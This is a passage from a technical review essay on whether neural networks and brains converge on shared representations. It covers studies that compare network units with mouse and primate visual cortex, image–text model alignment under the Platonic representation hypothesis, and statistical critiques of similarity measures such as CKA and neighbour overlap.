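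Ding and colleagues found the cells with a convolutional network, which might turn any data into the features that convolutional networks tend to learn. The match would then be between two networks. The recordings in animals largely answer this concern for the two-part structure, because a model can't make a real neuron respond to an image that the neuron doesn't favour. The team also simulated simple and complex cells, trained the same kind of model on their responses, and got back ordinary Gabor patterns. Electrode recordings gave similar results to the calcium imaging, and a different model architecture produced similar images.

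The link between the mouse cells and the network units depends on frequency, for which the evidence is less direct. The two-part images that worked in the animals tended to have finer detail in the variable part, but the tests that varied frequency separately, with bird photographs and gratings, were run only on the model. The simulated complex cells also showed a very slight preference for higher frequencies in the variable part, so the method may add a small bias, though far too small to account for the result.

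More seriously, the two features may not be the same. A high-low frequency detector responds to almost any fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other. A two-part mouse cell needs a particular pattern in its fixed part, and replacing that pattern with pieces of natural images cut the response to 55 per cent. But replacing the texture in its variable part with textures that suited other neurons cut the response only to 74 per cent, which suggests that the cell partly responds to fine texture in general. The mouse cell may therefore resemble the network unit more on one side of the border than on the other.

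High-low frequency detectors are also less common, making up about 6 per cent of the units in mixed3a, whereas almost all the modelled mouse neurons preferred borders. The comparison doesn't yet extend to circuits. Ding and colleagues examined wiring in a reconstructed piece of mouse cortex, but they didn't test whether a two-part cell receives high-frequency signals from one side and low-frequency signals from the other. They found that neurons tended to connect to others with greater tolerance for changes in the image. The difference from nearby unconnected pairs was small (0.16 against 0.14 on their scale), and the data came from only 19 neurons on the sending side.

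Ding and colleagues noticed the resemblance between mouse cells and high-low frequency detectors while studying something else, so they could decide afterwards what counted as similar. This makes their study not quite the test that Olah and colleagues proposed. However, Olah and colleagues had already named these detectors, along with curve detectors, as candidates for universal features in 2020, so nobody chose them from dozens of families after seeing the mouse results. The mouse cells are also evidence against the idea that the network feature is only a product of camera blur, since mice don't learn to see from photographs.

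This case is therefore better evidence for universality than the edge filters are, but it is far from a confirmed prediction. Researchers could test it directly and fairly easily by showing mice the artificial images that Schubert and colleagues used, with the angle and the frequency ratio varied separately, and by applying the mouse procedure to the fifteen units in mixed3a.

### Single units or directions

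All these comparisons assume that each unit stands for a single feature, but many units respond to several. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also found a layer with a clear car detector, after which the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Researchers call this superposition. The network represents each feature as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of units, and stores more features than it has units by letting the directions overlap. Two networks could therefore have the same car feature without having a car unit in common.

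Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared units with directions in both networks and brains. To find directions, they grouped images that produced similar patterns of activity and used the centre of each group. For each unit or direction, they then measured how similar the five images that activated it most looked on average. High similarity suggests that the unit or direction represents one thing. They checked this automatic measure against people's judgements from an earlier experiment, and it agreed moderately well for a network's early layers.

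In an early layer of a ResNet, the directions were easier to interpret than the units. The same was true of 449 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects, where the directions corresponded to things such as faces, round objects and keyboard keys. Klindt and colleagues also analysed brain scans of eight people, in which each unit was a small cube of tissue. The directions matched better than the units across people and across sessions.

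This would help explain why researchers sometimes fail to find matching units in systems that do share features. But comparing directions with single units is somewhat unfair to the units. A direction combines many units, which averages out noise and makes it more repeatable even if it has no special meaning. The method can also construct a corresponding direction in a second brain by averaging that brain's responses to the images in the original group, whereas a single unit has to match without any such adjustment. Klindt and colleagues also found that directions were easier to interpret than units even in untrained networks, so part of the difference can't be due to learning.

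Khosla, Williams and colleagues found in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) that brains and convolutional networks both consistently favour certain axes, in vision and in hearing, and that the axes of networks trained on natural inputs align with those in sensory cortex. This suggests that individual units are not arbitrary, and that rotating a network's activity would lose something important. Comparisons of whole representations usually ignore the choice of axes, but measures that take it into account distinguished better between rival models of the brain.

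The two findings are compatible, because units can be far from arbitrary without being the best possible description. Axes probably matter because most networks apply a nonlinear step to each unit separately. Suppose two units have inputs of 1 and −1, and the step replaces negative values with zero, giving (1, 0). If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees first, they become (1.41, 0), and the step leaves them unchanged. If we rotate after the step instead, we get (0.71, 0.71). The results differ, so the network's computation depends on which axes its units lie along. Firing rates can't be negative either, a restriction that also mattered in the smell and navigation networks. This explains why some axes are special in both networks and brains, but not why they should be the *same* axes, which presumably has more to do with the images and sounds.

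### Features without a known counterpart

Several of InceptionV1's families of units have no known equivalent in the brain, and at least two look like products of the training images. Some units detect fur parting in a particular direction, probably because more than a hundred of the thousand categories the network learned are breeds of dog. Others respond to the absence of colour, which helps the network recognise black-and-white photographs but would be of little use to an animal.

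V1 also contains neurons that prefer a direction of motion and neurons that compare the views from the two eyes. A network that receives one still photograph at a time can't learn either, because its input contains no motion and only one view. Other features of visual cortex may seem to be missing from networks because of how researchers search for them. Many neurons in monkey V1 and V4 fire steadily when the screen is blank and fire less when a particular pattern appears. Researchers who look only for the images that most excite a network unit would miss this kind of preference.

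Border ownership is the difference between image networks and visual cortex that is hardest to attribute to their inputs. Zhou, Friedman and von der Heydt reported in 2000 that many neurons in monkey V2, the area after V1, respond differently to the same edge depending on which side the object is on. They can do this even when the evidence about the object lies well outside their receptive fields. A still photograph contains that evidence too, but InceptionV1's boundary detectors, as far as anyone has described them, mostly detect a border without indicating which side it belongs to.

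## Dimensions shared by vision networks and primate visual cortex

Researchers have matched only a few network units to individual neurons. Most comparisons between image networks and primate brains measure how much the activity of a whole layer has in common with that of a whole region of cortex. These comparisons include the later stages of vision, which deal with objects, so they bear more directly on shared concepts than edge filters do.

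### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

The researchers show the same photographs to a network and to a person in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The scanner records a response from each voxel, a cube of tissue a millimetre or two across that contains many thousands of neurons. Each photograph therefore produces a list of unit activities in the network and a list of voxel responses in the brain, with no obvious correspondence between the two lists.

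One solution is linear prediction, which looks for a weighted sum of the network's units that reproduces a voxel's responses. If X holds the network's activities and y the voxel's responses, ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖².

The second term keeps the weights small, because with thousands of units and only hundreds of photographs, some combination of units would fit by accident. The researchers then apply the weights to new photographs and correlate the predictions with the actual responses.

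This method can give zero weight to any unit that doesn't improve its predictions. Suppose one unit in a network responds to animals and ninety-nine others respond to things the brain doesn't represent. The regression can predict an animal-selective voxel perfectly using only the animal unit, so the network scores as well as one in which every unit has a counterpart in the brain.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has no such weights in its basic form. For every pair of photographs, it measures how different the network's two activity patterns are, often as 1 minus their correlation. It does the same for the brain and then correlates the two sets of differences. With 436 photographs, there are 94,830 pairs. A network that has the right information in the wrong proportions gets a lower RSA score. For example, if a network's activity varies mostly with colour and only slightly with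 whether something is alive, and the cortex does the opposite, linear prediction can be perfect while the RSA score is low.

Some researchers combine the two methods. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compares networks with human inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of vision, using 62 images of faces, objects and places. The researchers reweighted the features within each layer, and then the layers, to best fit the brain's geometry. They tested the result on new images and new people, so overfitting can't explain the good scores. But the fitting adjusted how much each feature counts, one of the main ways the networks could have differed from the brain and from one another.

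### Choosing images on which networks agree

If networks resemble brains because they have all converged, the resemblance should be strongest where the networks agree among themselves. Hosseini, Casto and colleagues tested this for both vision and language in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024). They identified one set of stimuli that a group of high-performing networks represented alike and another that the networks represented differently, then compared the networks with human brain responses to each set. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) summarises the result as showing that networks and brains diverge on the stimuli where the networks disagree most with each other.

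Shared mistakes are evidently not the only reason the networks agree, since mistakes alone would not have brought them closer to the brain. However, the experiment doesn't explain why some stimuli produce agreement. A photograph of one clear object may evoke a distinctive response in almost any visual system, while a cluttered scene may not. *Barycentric alignment* also argues that the field still lacks stable measures of agreement for individual stimuli, so some images might move from one set to the other if a different group of networks were used.

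### More than 200,000 dimensions

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored the networks' dimensions instead of the images. They found the dimensions by principal component analysis, which takes the direction in which a layer's activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They used 72,128 photographs to find these directions and another 872, which all eight people in a large fMRI dataset had seen, to score them.

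The universality of a dimension d is

U(d) = median of r(d, 1), r(d, 2), …, r(d, m),

where r(d, j) is the correlation between the dimension's actual values on held-out photographs and the values predicted by a linear regression from network j. For brain similarity, Chen and Bonner predicted the same dimension from each person's visual cortex and averaged over the eight people. This reverses the usual direction of prediction, so a dimension with no counterpart in the brain gets a score near zero instead of dropping out of the calculation.

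They did this for four groups of networks. The table gives the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity in each group, before and after allowing for how much variance each dimension carries.

| Networks in the group | Dimensions | Correlation | Allowing for variance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with different random starts | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
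| 9 trained on different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The tasks in the third group included classifying objects, detecting how far an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. In every trained group, most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, and a small minority scored high on both. Very few dimensions resembled the brain without also being common to the other networks. A brain-like feature would show that pattern if it depended on a particular architecture or task.

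The correlations alone are weaker evidence than they look, because they are highest in the untrained networks. Some dimensions are easier to predict from any network or brain. The level of brain similarity is more informative. It rises steeply among the most universal dimensions of trained networks but stays much lower for the shared dimensions of untrained networks. The results also held when Chen and Bonner matched each dimension to a single unit or voxel without reweighting, so a flexible mapping doesn't explain them.

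Highly universal dimensions also occur in late layers and capture more than simple features. In the last layer before the output, the 100 most universal dimensions of the nine networks trained on different tasks grouped photographs by subject, such as people, sports, animals and food. Chen and Bonner used a language model to measure the similarity of captions that people had written for the photographs, then compared it with this grouping. The correlation was 0.37 for these dimensions, 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions, and 0.05 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks.

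They also reduced each network to its ten, or even five, most universal dimensions and repeated a standard RSA. The trained networks' match with visual cortex didn't fall, and on the whole rose slightly. This doesn't by itself establish that networks and brains share a core of fewer than ten dimensions and that little else matters.

But RSA gives most of its weight to the dimensions with the most variance. With squared distances, if one dimension has a variance of 100 and ninety-nine others have 0.1 each, the first accounts for about 91 per cent of the average distance between two images. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found that the variance in the same fMRI dataset declines gradually over thousands of dimensions, and that people share many of them. For one person, variance fell roughly as the dimension's rank to the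 power −1.6. The exact exponent depends on how it is estimated, but one near that value would put about 82 per cent of the variance in the first ten dimensions. Ten dimensions can therefore give a good RSA score while leaving out much of what human brains share.

Chen and Bonner started from the networks' dimensions, so they could not have found a dimension that people share and networks lack. Such dimensions probably exist. Bosch and colleagues point out that models rarely reach the noise ceiling, the best score that the noise in brain recordings allows, so the models miss some of what people's brains have in common.

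### What 162 models have in common

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined the content of shared dimensions in a larger and more varied collection. They gave 162 vision models the same 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs from the activity patterns z in its second-to-last layer:

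Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

They then looked for a table W, with no negative entries, such that

S ≈ WWᵀ.

W has one row per photograph and 50 columns, which are the model's dimensions. Two photographs count as similar to the extent that they have high values in the same columns. If both have 0.8 in a column that picks out animals, that column adds 0.64 to their similarity. As in the smell network with only positive weights, one column can't cancel out what another adds, which tends to make the columns easier to interpret.

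Mahner and colleagues scored universality by pairing each model's 50 columns one-to-one with those of every other model. They averaged how closely each column matched its partners and corrected the average for chance agreement.

The scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Agreement between independent runs on a single model was typically about 0.84, which is a realistic maximum. Even the most universal dimension reached only 64 per cent of that, so these dimensions are far from being common to every model.

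Online participants labelled 1,059 representative dimensions after looking at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each. They found no interpretable pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. In 80 per cent of the most universal, they saw a shared kind of object or concept, sometimes together with a visual likeness. The most universal dimensions also followed object categories more closely. Differences between the 1,854 categories accounted for about 78 per cent of the variance in the most universal tenth of dimensions, compared with about 29 per cent in the least universal tenth.

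Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques (the correlation across models was 0.74). They were also better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). Mahner and colleagues then split each model's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted the macaque recordings better and got 42 per cent of the human choices right, against 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent by chance. The improvement is consistent but small, given that Hebart and colleagues, who collected such judgements for a 2020 study, estimated that a perfect model would get about two-thirds right.

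Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single choice of architecture, training objective or data accounts for universality. Their evidence on architecture is fairly convincing, since 64 models trained on the same classification task showed no significant difference between convolutional networks, transformers and other designs. The evidence on objectives is much weaker. In one comparison of nine models, some trained on images alone and others on images with captions, the objective accounted for an estimated 38 per cent of the variation in universality, but this effect was not statistically significant. With so few models, the test could easily miss a real effect of that size.

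Another comparison, of the Taskonomy networks, did find a large effect. These networks share an architecture and training photographs but were trained on different tasks, such as estimating depth, removing noise or classifying objects. The task explained about 60 per cent of the variation in their universality, which was highest for object classification and lowest for noise removal. All the groups of tasks also scored low, averaging between 0.05 and 0.12 compared with a median of 0.22 for the full collection of 162 models. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrow training tasks, but the photographs, which show the insides of buildings, may also be responsible. In either case, these networks mostly did not develop the dimensions that other models share, even though they learned from real photographs.

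### Whether unshared dimensions are errors

*Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations* (Fedorenko, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2025) set up a conference debate on a strict version of these ideas, which holds that people share everything that networks have in common and nothing that is peculiar to one network. The organisers noted that, if this were true, comparing models to find the most brain-like one would be pointless. Bonner and Hosseini argued for the strict version.

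Applied to dimensions instead of whole models, the Anna Karenina scenario implies that shared dimensions capture the true structure of the world and that unshared ones are each network's own errors. Chen and Bonner's results fit this fairly well, since few of their dimensions resembled the brain without also being universal. But many dimensions had middling scores for both universality and similarity to the brain, and Chen and Bonner advise researchers to keep looking for designs that model the brain better.

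A network dimension can be absent from the brain without being an error. Bosch and colleagues give the example of two networks, one trained to recognise dog breeds and the other to detect tumours, which need different features although neither has a worse model of the world. Some differences between networks and people are also systematic, which random errors should not be. For example, standard classifiers tend to rely more on texture than people do.

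Two of Mahner and colleagues' results also count against the idea. When they removed dimensions one at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarities, the model-specific dimensions mattered as much as the universal ones (the correlation between universality and importance was 0.01). If unshared dimensions were errors, models with more of them should perform worse, but across 101 models, universality had almost no correlation with accuracy at classifying photographs (−0.04). A defender could reasonably object that one classification test is too narrow a measure of how well a model represents the world, but would then need a measure other than agreement with other models, or the claim becomes circular.

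### Images that only the network recognises

All the comparisons so far use ordinary photographs, in which features such as fur and dogs' bodies usually occur together. If a network relies on one and the brain on the other, a regression or RSA score may not reveal the difference.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues devised a way to separate such cases in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In colour science, metamers are lights with different physical spectra that look the same to people. A model metamer is an input x′ that one layer of a network treats the same as a natural image x:

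f(x′) ≈ f(x).

To make one, the researchers started from noise and adjusted it until the layer's activity matched its activity for the natural image. The result did not have to look like the original. They then asked people what it showed. If the network discards only the details that people also ignore, people should still recognise the object.

People often could not recognise metamers made from late layers, although the networks classified them like the originals. This happened in both vision and hearing networks, whether or not they were trained with labels. Certain changes to the networks made their metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. The usual brain-based benchmarks did not identify the networks whose metamers people could recognise, so a network can predict brain activity well and still treat two things as identical when they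 seem completely different to a person.

Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, and their success was a good predictor of people's. The metamers therefore partly support the Anna Karenina reading, because people did not share what was peculiar to one network. But they are a serious problem for the view that a high similarity score means a network has the human concept, because the network's category includes images that the human category does not, just as a classifier's toaster category included a slightly altered apple.

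### Better models and the brain

If the Platonic hypothesis is right and brains share the same representation, models should become more brain-like as they improve. They did for some years, but Linsley, Feng and Serre reported in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that the match levelled off on three benchmarks of primate vision, and in some cases got worse, as networks approached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that the newer networks may use visual strategies that primates don't.

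If a proponent answers that these networks now represent reality better than primates do, and that the brain is wrong where they differ, then a match with the brain can't count for much in favour of the hypothesis either.

### Why this looks like evidence for natural abstractions

Some proponents of the natural abstraction hypothesis consider Chen and Bonner's study among the strongest evidence for it. Some of these dimensions group animals, food and people, and they appear in networks that never learned to name anything. Mahner and colleagues' participants could usually say what the universal dimensions had in common, which is directly relevant to whether the shared abstractions are human ones. The macaque recordings show that a brain without language has at least some of the same structure, although macaques and people inherited much of their visual cortex from a common ancestor.

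These results are good evidence against the view that networks resemble brains only because engineers chose a particular architecture or task. They are much weaker evidence that the shared dimensions reflect the structure of the world itself, because people took nearly all the photographs. Many of the networks learned from ImageNet, whose makers searched the internet for pictures that matched a list of nouns. Photographers usually choose a subject, centre it and leave out whatever seems uninteresting, so even a network trained without labels learns from people's choices about what counts as an object worth photographing. The test pictures have the same bias, and those used for the 162 models were already sorted into human categories.

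Some evidence suggests that the choice of training photographs is not decisive. Guth and Ménard report in *On the universality of neural codes in vision* that networks trained on different collections of labelled images have similar statistics in their weights. Chen and Bonner compared four networks that had the same architecture and objective but were trained on different kinds of picture, including faces, places and objects. Some dimensions were common to all four, and these were again the most brain-like. Mahner and colleagues analysed what appear to be the same four networks and found that the one trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, about half that of the networks trained on varied objects. These results are compatible, because networks trained on different pictures can share a few dimensions even if they differ in many others.

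Even those four collections consist of natural images that people selected. Chen and Bonner leave open whether the shared dimensions are an efficient code for natural images or a model of the objects and materials that produce those images. A more demanding test would be to train networks on footage that nobody framed, such as video from cameras worn by animals, and score them on scenes of little interest to people. If the same dimensions still appeared, photographers' choices could not explain them.

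## Agreement between image models and text models

People chose what to include in nearly all the pictures that image networks learn from, and those choices could partly explain why the networks treat the same things as similar. But if a network trained only on text also treats those things as similar, the choice of pictures can't be the whole explanation. People also choose what to write about, so comparing image networks with text networks doesn't remove human choices altogether. It is still the most direct test of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that networks converge even when they receive different kinds of input.

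### Pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to image models and the captions to language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a text. They scored how well an image model matched a language model by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which compares each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the image model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model.

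Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with the image models, and the relationship was nearly linear. Better image models also matched the language models more closely. Overlap was higher still for CLIP models, but these learn from pictures together with their captions, so they are not independent evidence. The highest score was only 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

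Part of the gap may come from the captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows. To test this, the researchers used pictures with very detailed descriptions and had a language model shorten the descriptions to various lengths. Longer descriptions produced more overlap between the text models and the image models, as one would expect if two models can agree only about information that both receive.

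The researchers also compared 78 image models with one another. Models that did well on many of 19 visual tasks resembled each other, while weak models varied more. However, 49 of the 78 had the same small architecture and training objective but different training images, some of which were artificial. Models trained on different artificial images would probably do badly on photographs and also differ from one another. Some of the variety among weak models may therefore come from differences in their training images.

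The picture–caption result depends on several choices. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They averaged the language model's activity over the whole caption, because activity at the last word alone showed no strong agreement. They first tried a different measure, CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among image models. They had a reason to prefer a measure based on nearest neighbours, since it may not matter exactly how much very dissimilar things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, differ. But they settled on this measure after another had shown little, so the result should count for somewhat less as evidence, for a reason similar to the one that applies to the search for grid cells.

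### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of tasks a model learns, its size, and a preference for simple solutions.

Many different representations, including one of colour alone, are enough to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Far fewer also distinguish a tomato from a red ball and predict which one will bounce. Each extra task rules out some of these representations, so models that do well on many tasks have fewer ways to differ. Predicting the next word works like many tasks at once, since it can require grammar, arithmetic or geography. The argument applies only to general-purpose systems, so a program that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common with one that predicts the shapes of proteins.

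On this account, size matters because a small model may be unable to represent the best solution. Two small models would then learn different approximations of it, while two large ones could both reach it. But a large model can represent the same data in many more ways, most of them needlessly complicated. Huh and colleagues therefore add that training favours simple solutions, and that this bias becomes stronger as models grow.

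The argument from size assumes that there is a single best representation. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues analyse a case in which there are infinitely many. Suppose that a network represents an input as h(x) and computes its output with a table of weights W. For any invertible matrix V,

W h(x) = (W V⁻¹)(V h(x)),

so a second network with the representation V h(x) can produce exactly the same outputs. V can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the distances between items. In a linear network trained to reproduce its own input, Shi and colleagues prove that the random starting weights determine the amounts of stretching, and that more data doesn't remove the difference. A penalty on large weights does remove it. In this example, then, a preference for simple solutions does the work that a large amount of data cannot. The lesson may not carry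 over to large models, since several of the theory's predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions.

### The argument from co-occurrence

The mathematical argument about the camera and the writer concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell real pairs of neighbouring observations from random ones. Bayes' rule shows where its formula comes from. If a fraction q of the training pairs are real, the odds that a given pair (a, b) is real are

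q P(a, b) / [(1 − q) P(a) P(b)].

The logarithm of these odds is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant, log[q/(1 − q)], which is zero if half the pairs are real. The network gives its answer as the inner product of the two representations, so a perfect learner has

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + constant.

The derivation assumes that pictures and words both record events one-to-one, which makes the PMI the same for both. It also assumes plentiful data, successful training, a set of discrete events, and a set of vectors with the required inner products. Such vectors don't exist for every table of numbers. Huh and colleagues prove that they exist if each event recurs close to itself often enough. But their proof also assumes that no two different events occur together more often than chance, which excludes the cases that matter most, such as dogs and leads. They describe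 the condition as somewhat strict and think a weaker one would probably do. Most language models are not contrastive learners, so the argument also relies on other research suggesting that predicting words teaches a model similar co-occurrence statistics.

Colour provides a small test on real data. Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in photographs, and placed colours close together if they co-occurred much more often than chance would predict. They also arranged 20 colours by how similarly two language models represented sentences naming them. The arrangements from photographs and from language models both roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive differences between colours. The match is striking for models trained only on text, but colour is unusually orderly, since three numbers can specify any shade.

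### Translation without paired examples

If two models' representations have the same overall shape, it should be possible to align them without knowing which points correspond, as one can align two unlabelled maps by matching their coastlines. Huh and colleagues suggested that convergence could make this possible. In 2025 Jha and colleagues did it for text embeddings, the lists of numbers with which models represent passages of text. Their system learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's without being given any passage in both forms. It was trained to make its translations statistically indistinguishable from the second model's real embeddings, and to recover the original embedding when translating back. The translations came close to what the second model would have produced, even when the models differed in architecture and training data.

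Translation without paired examples is evidence of more than shared neighbours, because the translator has to use the arrangement of the whole collection. But all the passages were text, and the models had probably learned from overlapping parts of the internet. The translator could also bend and stretch the space, so its success doesn't show that the original distances matched.

### How unrelated models can appear similar

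*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two common practices give larger models higher similarity scores even if the models have nothing in common.

One is to use wide layers with too few test items. The problem affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole table of similarities instead of just the nearest neighbours. Let K and L be the tables for two models, adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. In its linear form,

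CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. Unrelated models can score well above 0, because the diagonal entries agree automatically. These entries compare each item with itself, so they are high in both tables.

Suppose that there are n items and that each model has d units, whose activities are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. Each diagonal entry is about d, so the squares of the diagonal entries add up to about nd². The other entries, roughly n² of them, have a typical size of √d, and their squares add up to about n²d. When we multiply the two tables together, the products of these other entries mostly cancel out, leaving only the diagonal. Hence

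CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n).

Two unrelated models score about 0.5 with 1,024 items and 1,023 units, and about 0.89 with eight times as many units as items. Activity in real networks varies along fewer independent directions, so the chance score is lower, but it still rises with the effective number of dimensions.

Neighbour overlap does not have this problem. If the models are unrelated, each of an item's ten neighbours in one model has a 10/1,023 chance of being among its ten neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is about 0.01, regardless of the number of units. A score of 0.16 is about sixteen times that.

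The other practice is to compare every pair of layers and report the best match, which can inflate any measure. Two models with 2 layers each give 4 comparisons, while two with 128 layers give 16,384, and the highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Gröger and colleagues derive an upper limit on this inflation that grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so the limit is about 2.6 times as high for the deeper pair. Adjacent layers usually resemble each other, which reduces the effect in practice.

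Their remedy is a permutation test. They shuffle the items for one of the models, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. In each repetition, every layer gets the same shuffle. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

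calibrated score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. A perfect score stays at 1, and a score at or below the threshold becomes 0.

### Who is near whom

Gröger and colleagues repeated the picture–caption experiment with 204 pairs of models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. For another global measure, how well a rotation maps one model's activity onto the other's, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby items, and found no agreement after calibration. So agreement about which items were close together increased with ability, but agreement about how close they were did not. Comparisons between video models and language models gave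 similar results.

They call their conclusion the Aristotelian representation hypothesis: networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because two models that agree on every distance must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. Calibration weakened the global trend but did not eliminate it, since a correlation of 0.45 remained.

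*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation for this pattern. Suppose every item has a short list of attributes, such as "animal" or "outdoors", and each model represents an item by adding up one direction for each of its attributes. The lists are the same for all models, but the directions and the weight given to each attribute differ. Items that share many attributes will be close together in any good model. The distances between other items depend more on each model's weights and on noise, so they may differ between models.

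Some of the paper's experiments fit this account. When the researchers extracted a small set of active features from each representation, these often matched across models better than the original activity did. Text models' representations also matched better for common English words than for rare ones, as expected if a shortage of examples makes representations noisy. The paper suggests that wider models may match better for a legitimate reason, because they have room to keep attributes more separate. It also questions whether calculations with independent random numbers apply to trained networks. That is a reasonable objection to the Gaussian example, but it doesn't apply to the permutation test, which shuffles the models' real activity.

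### Disputes about the surviving trend

By October 2026 two groups had challenged the conclusion that convergence is only local. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, not on the distances between them, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. The two measures could therefore give different results for this reason, rather than because local structure converges and global structure doesn't.

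To separate the two, they needed a global measure that also ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, and counted how many links two models' trees had in common. This overlap also tended to rise with model ability after calibration. They then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared link a weight of

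exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t),

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and t sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If one length is twice the other, the weight is 0.5 when t is 1 and practically zero when t is 0.01. As You and colleagues made t smaller, agreement weakened and the trend flattened for both measures. They conclude that models converge on relations, both local and global, much more than on distances. Their strictest setting, t = 0.0001, says little, because even a 1 per cent difference in length reduces the weight to almost nothing. No two noisy systems would pass such a test.

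Shi and colleagues dispute the claim about global relations. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, about 88 per cent of the links shared by two trees were of this kind, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one. The trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but there was no established trend with model size.

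They also question whether Gröger and colleagues showed that the global trend is an artefact. The layers with the highest chance scores tend to set the threshold in the permutation test, and these need not be the layers that match best. For example, a hypothetical small model might have a best CKA score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.35 because another of its layers has a very high effective dimension. The calibrated scores would be 0.22 and 0.08, so the larger model would appear to match less well, even though its best layer may have improved.

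In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum score over layers turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed position, either halfway through the language model or at its end, calibration did not reverse the trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, because the permutation test can show that a score exceeds chance, but the size of the calibrated score also depends on layers unrelated to the match.

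Even a real difference in distances need not mean that two models have learned different relations. Shi and colleagues analyse two contrastive learners with plentiful data from the same simple world but slightly different training objectives. One recovers the squared distance D between two items, and the other recovers

2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a fixed property of that world. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is the same, so both learners have identical neighbours and spanning trees, but one distance is no longer double the other and CKA falls below 1. This matters for the original hypothesis, whose mathematical argument predicts agreement on all distances while its main evidence concerns neighbours.

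How much image and language models' nearest neighbours overlap also depends on the number of test items. Shi and colleagues discuss *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026), in which the overlap collapsed on larger collections. Ten neighbours out of about a thousand items are the closest 1 per cent, while ten out of a million are the closest thousandth of 1 per cent. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap did not collapse. Koepke and colleagues infer that the shared structure is coarse, and Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse comes at least partly from measuring at a finer scale. The two readings are compatible. An image model and a language model may both place a spaniel among dogs without agreeing on which other dog is nearest, and the caption may not contain enough information to decide. This coarse agreement could still be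 enough for both models to share the concept of a dog.

### Untrained networks that agree

A score above chance does not show that training produced the agreement. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems from four tests covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average linear CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights.

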